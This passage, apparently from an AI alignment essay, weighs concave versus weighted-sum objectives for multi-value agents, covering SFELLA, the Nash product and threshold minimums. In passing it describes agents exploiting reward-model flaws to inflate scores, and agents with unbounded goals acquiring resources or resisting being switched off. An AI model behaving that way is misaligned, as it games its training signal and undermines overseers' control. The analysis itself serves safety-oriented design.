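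Suppose a reward model is accurate up to 10 points, and every point above 10 comes from exploiting a flaw in it. Scores of (20, 0) are then worth 10 in total, while scores of (8, 8) are worth 16. Someone who cared only about the true total would want a function that stops rewarding scores above 10, which makes it concave.

The argument holds only if the measure overstates high scores by a larger proportion than low ones. If it overstates every score by the same proportion, giving it a lower weight is enough. The argument also does not obviously justify SFELLA's treatment of losses. SFELLA magnifies extremely bad scores, but if those are often mistakes too, the agent should discount them. One reason to take losses at face value is that an agent that maximizes its score will seek out errors that raise the score and avoid those that lower it. That would support counting losses in full, but not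 counting each further point of loss more than the last.

A second reason is uncertainty about the weights. Smith and colleagues argue that no one can determine a precise conversion rate between moral values, so a cautious agent should avoid a very bad result on any of them. But uncertainty alone does not lead to a concave function. Suppose the weight on health is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, with the rest on freedom. Then (50, 50) is worth 50 for certain, while (100, 20) is worth between 20 and 100, and 60 on average. An agent that maximizes expected value should use the average weight, which gives a weighted sum and favours (100, 20).

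An agent that is unsure of the weights picks (50, 50) over (100, 20) only if it is cautious enough. If it considers only the worst possible weight, it compares 50 with 20 and picks (50, 50), as the minimum rule does. If it uses a milder form of caution and averages the logarithm of the value over all the possible weights, it treats (100, 20) as equivalent to a certain 55 and still picks (100, 20). The case for concavity therefore depends on how bad a mistake would be, and is strongest when the damage would be permanent. The two bottle tasks fit this pattern, since the plain sum lost a quarter of the achievable score when dropped bottles broke, but nothing when the agent could pick them up again.

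Pihlakas's third reason is that an agent with limited goals has less to gain from extreme actions. Once it reaches its targets, it has little reason to acquire more resources or resist being switched off. This benefit depends on the targets being within reach. The squared penalty has an upper limit of zero and no lower limit, so an agent far from a target has a great deal to gain. Pihlakas also warns that an agent could devote enormous resources to making sure it is safe unless safety has diminishing returns too.

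### Objections and replies

One objection to concave objectives is that they depend on where zero is set, which the data used to train language models do not determine. When people compare two answers, their choices reveal only the difference between the answers' rewards. Adding the same amount to every reward leaves those differences unchanged but can reverse a ranking under the Nash product.

Designers can respond by choosing a meaningful zero and stating it openly. *Projection Optimization* does this by assuming that a known base model has the same average reward on every objective. That makes the calculation possible, but if the base model is very helpful and often dishonest, the assumption hides the imbalance that a concave function is supposed to correct. SFELLA's zero, doing nothing, is easier to understand, but it has a drawback when doing nothing is itself harmful, because losses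 the agent causes by acting then count for far more than losses it could have prevented.

Another objection is that the result depends on how the designer lists the values, much as people's even splits depend on the categories in front of them. Under the squared penalty, a shortfall of 10 points on one objective gives a penalty of 100. If the designer divides that objective into ten parts, each one point short, the total penalty falls to 10. Pihlakas recognizes this risk, giving the example of a large disparity between the sexes that nearly vanishes when an agent measures it person by person. The designer can prevent this error by adding up closely related measures first and applying the concave function only to the totals, but must still decide how to group them, such as whether privacy is part of freedom or a separate value. A weighted sum is less sensitive to that decision because the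 designer can divide the weight between the parts.

The most important practical objection to concave objectives, that they block worthwhile trade-offs, applies to those with extreme curvature. Under SFELLA, for example, a loss of 2 points on one objective rules out any action that gains less than 594 on another. The square-root rule, which is close to the average answers in the war dilemma, blocks few trades that a plain sum would accept. If two values start at 50 and one falls to 20, the other must rise to 80 to compensate under a plain sum, 93.5 under the square-root rule and 125 under the Nash product.

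Mild curvature, however, does little to prevent a large gain in helpfulness from outweighing a serious violation, which is the failure that worries critics of the weighted sum. A designer could combine a hard minimum for each value with a mildly concave function above it. The threshold rule in the gridworlds was a simple version of a hard minimum, and it solved Sokoban, where SFELLA mostly failed. This design makes explicit which losses are unacceptable, but people have to agree on the minimums. Most of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups wanted a minimum income but disagreed widely about its level, and a minimum for honesty would probably be harder to agree on.
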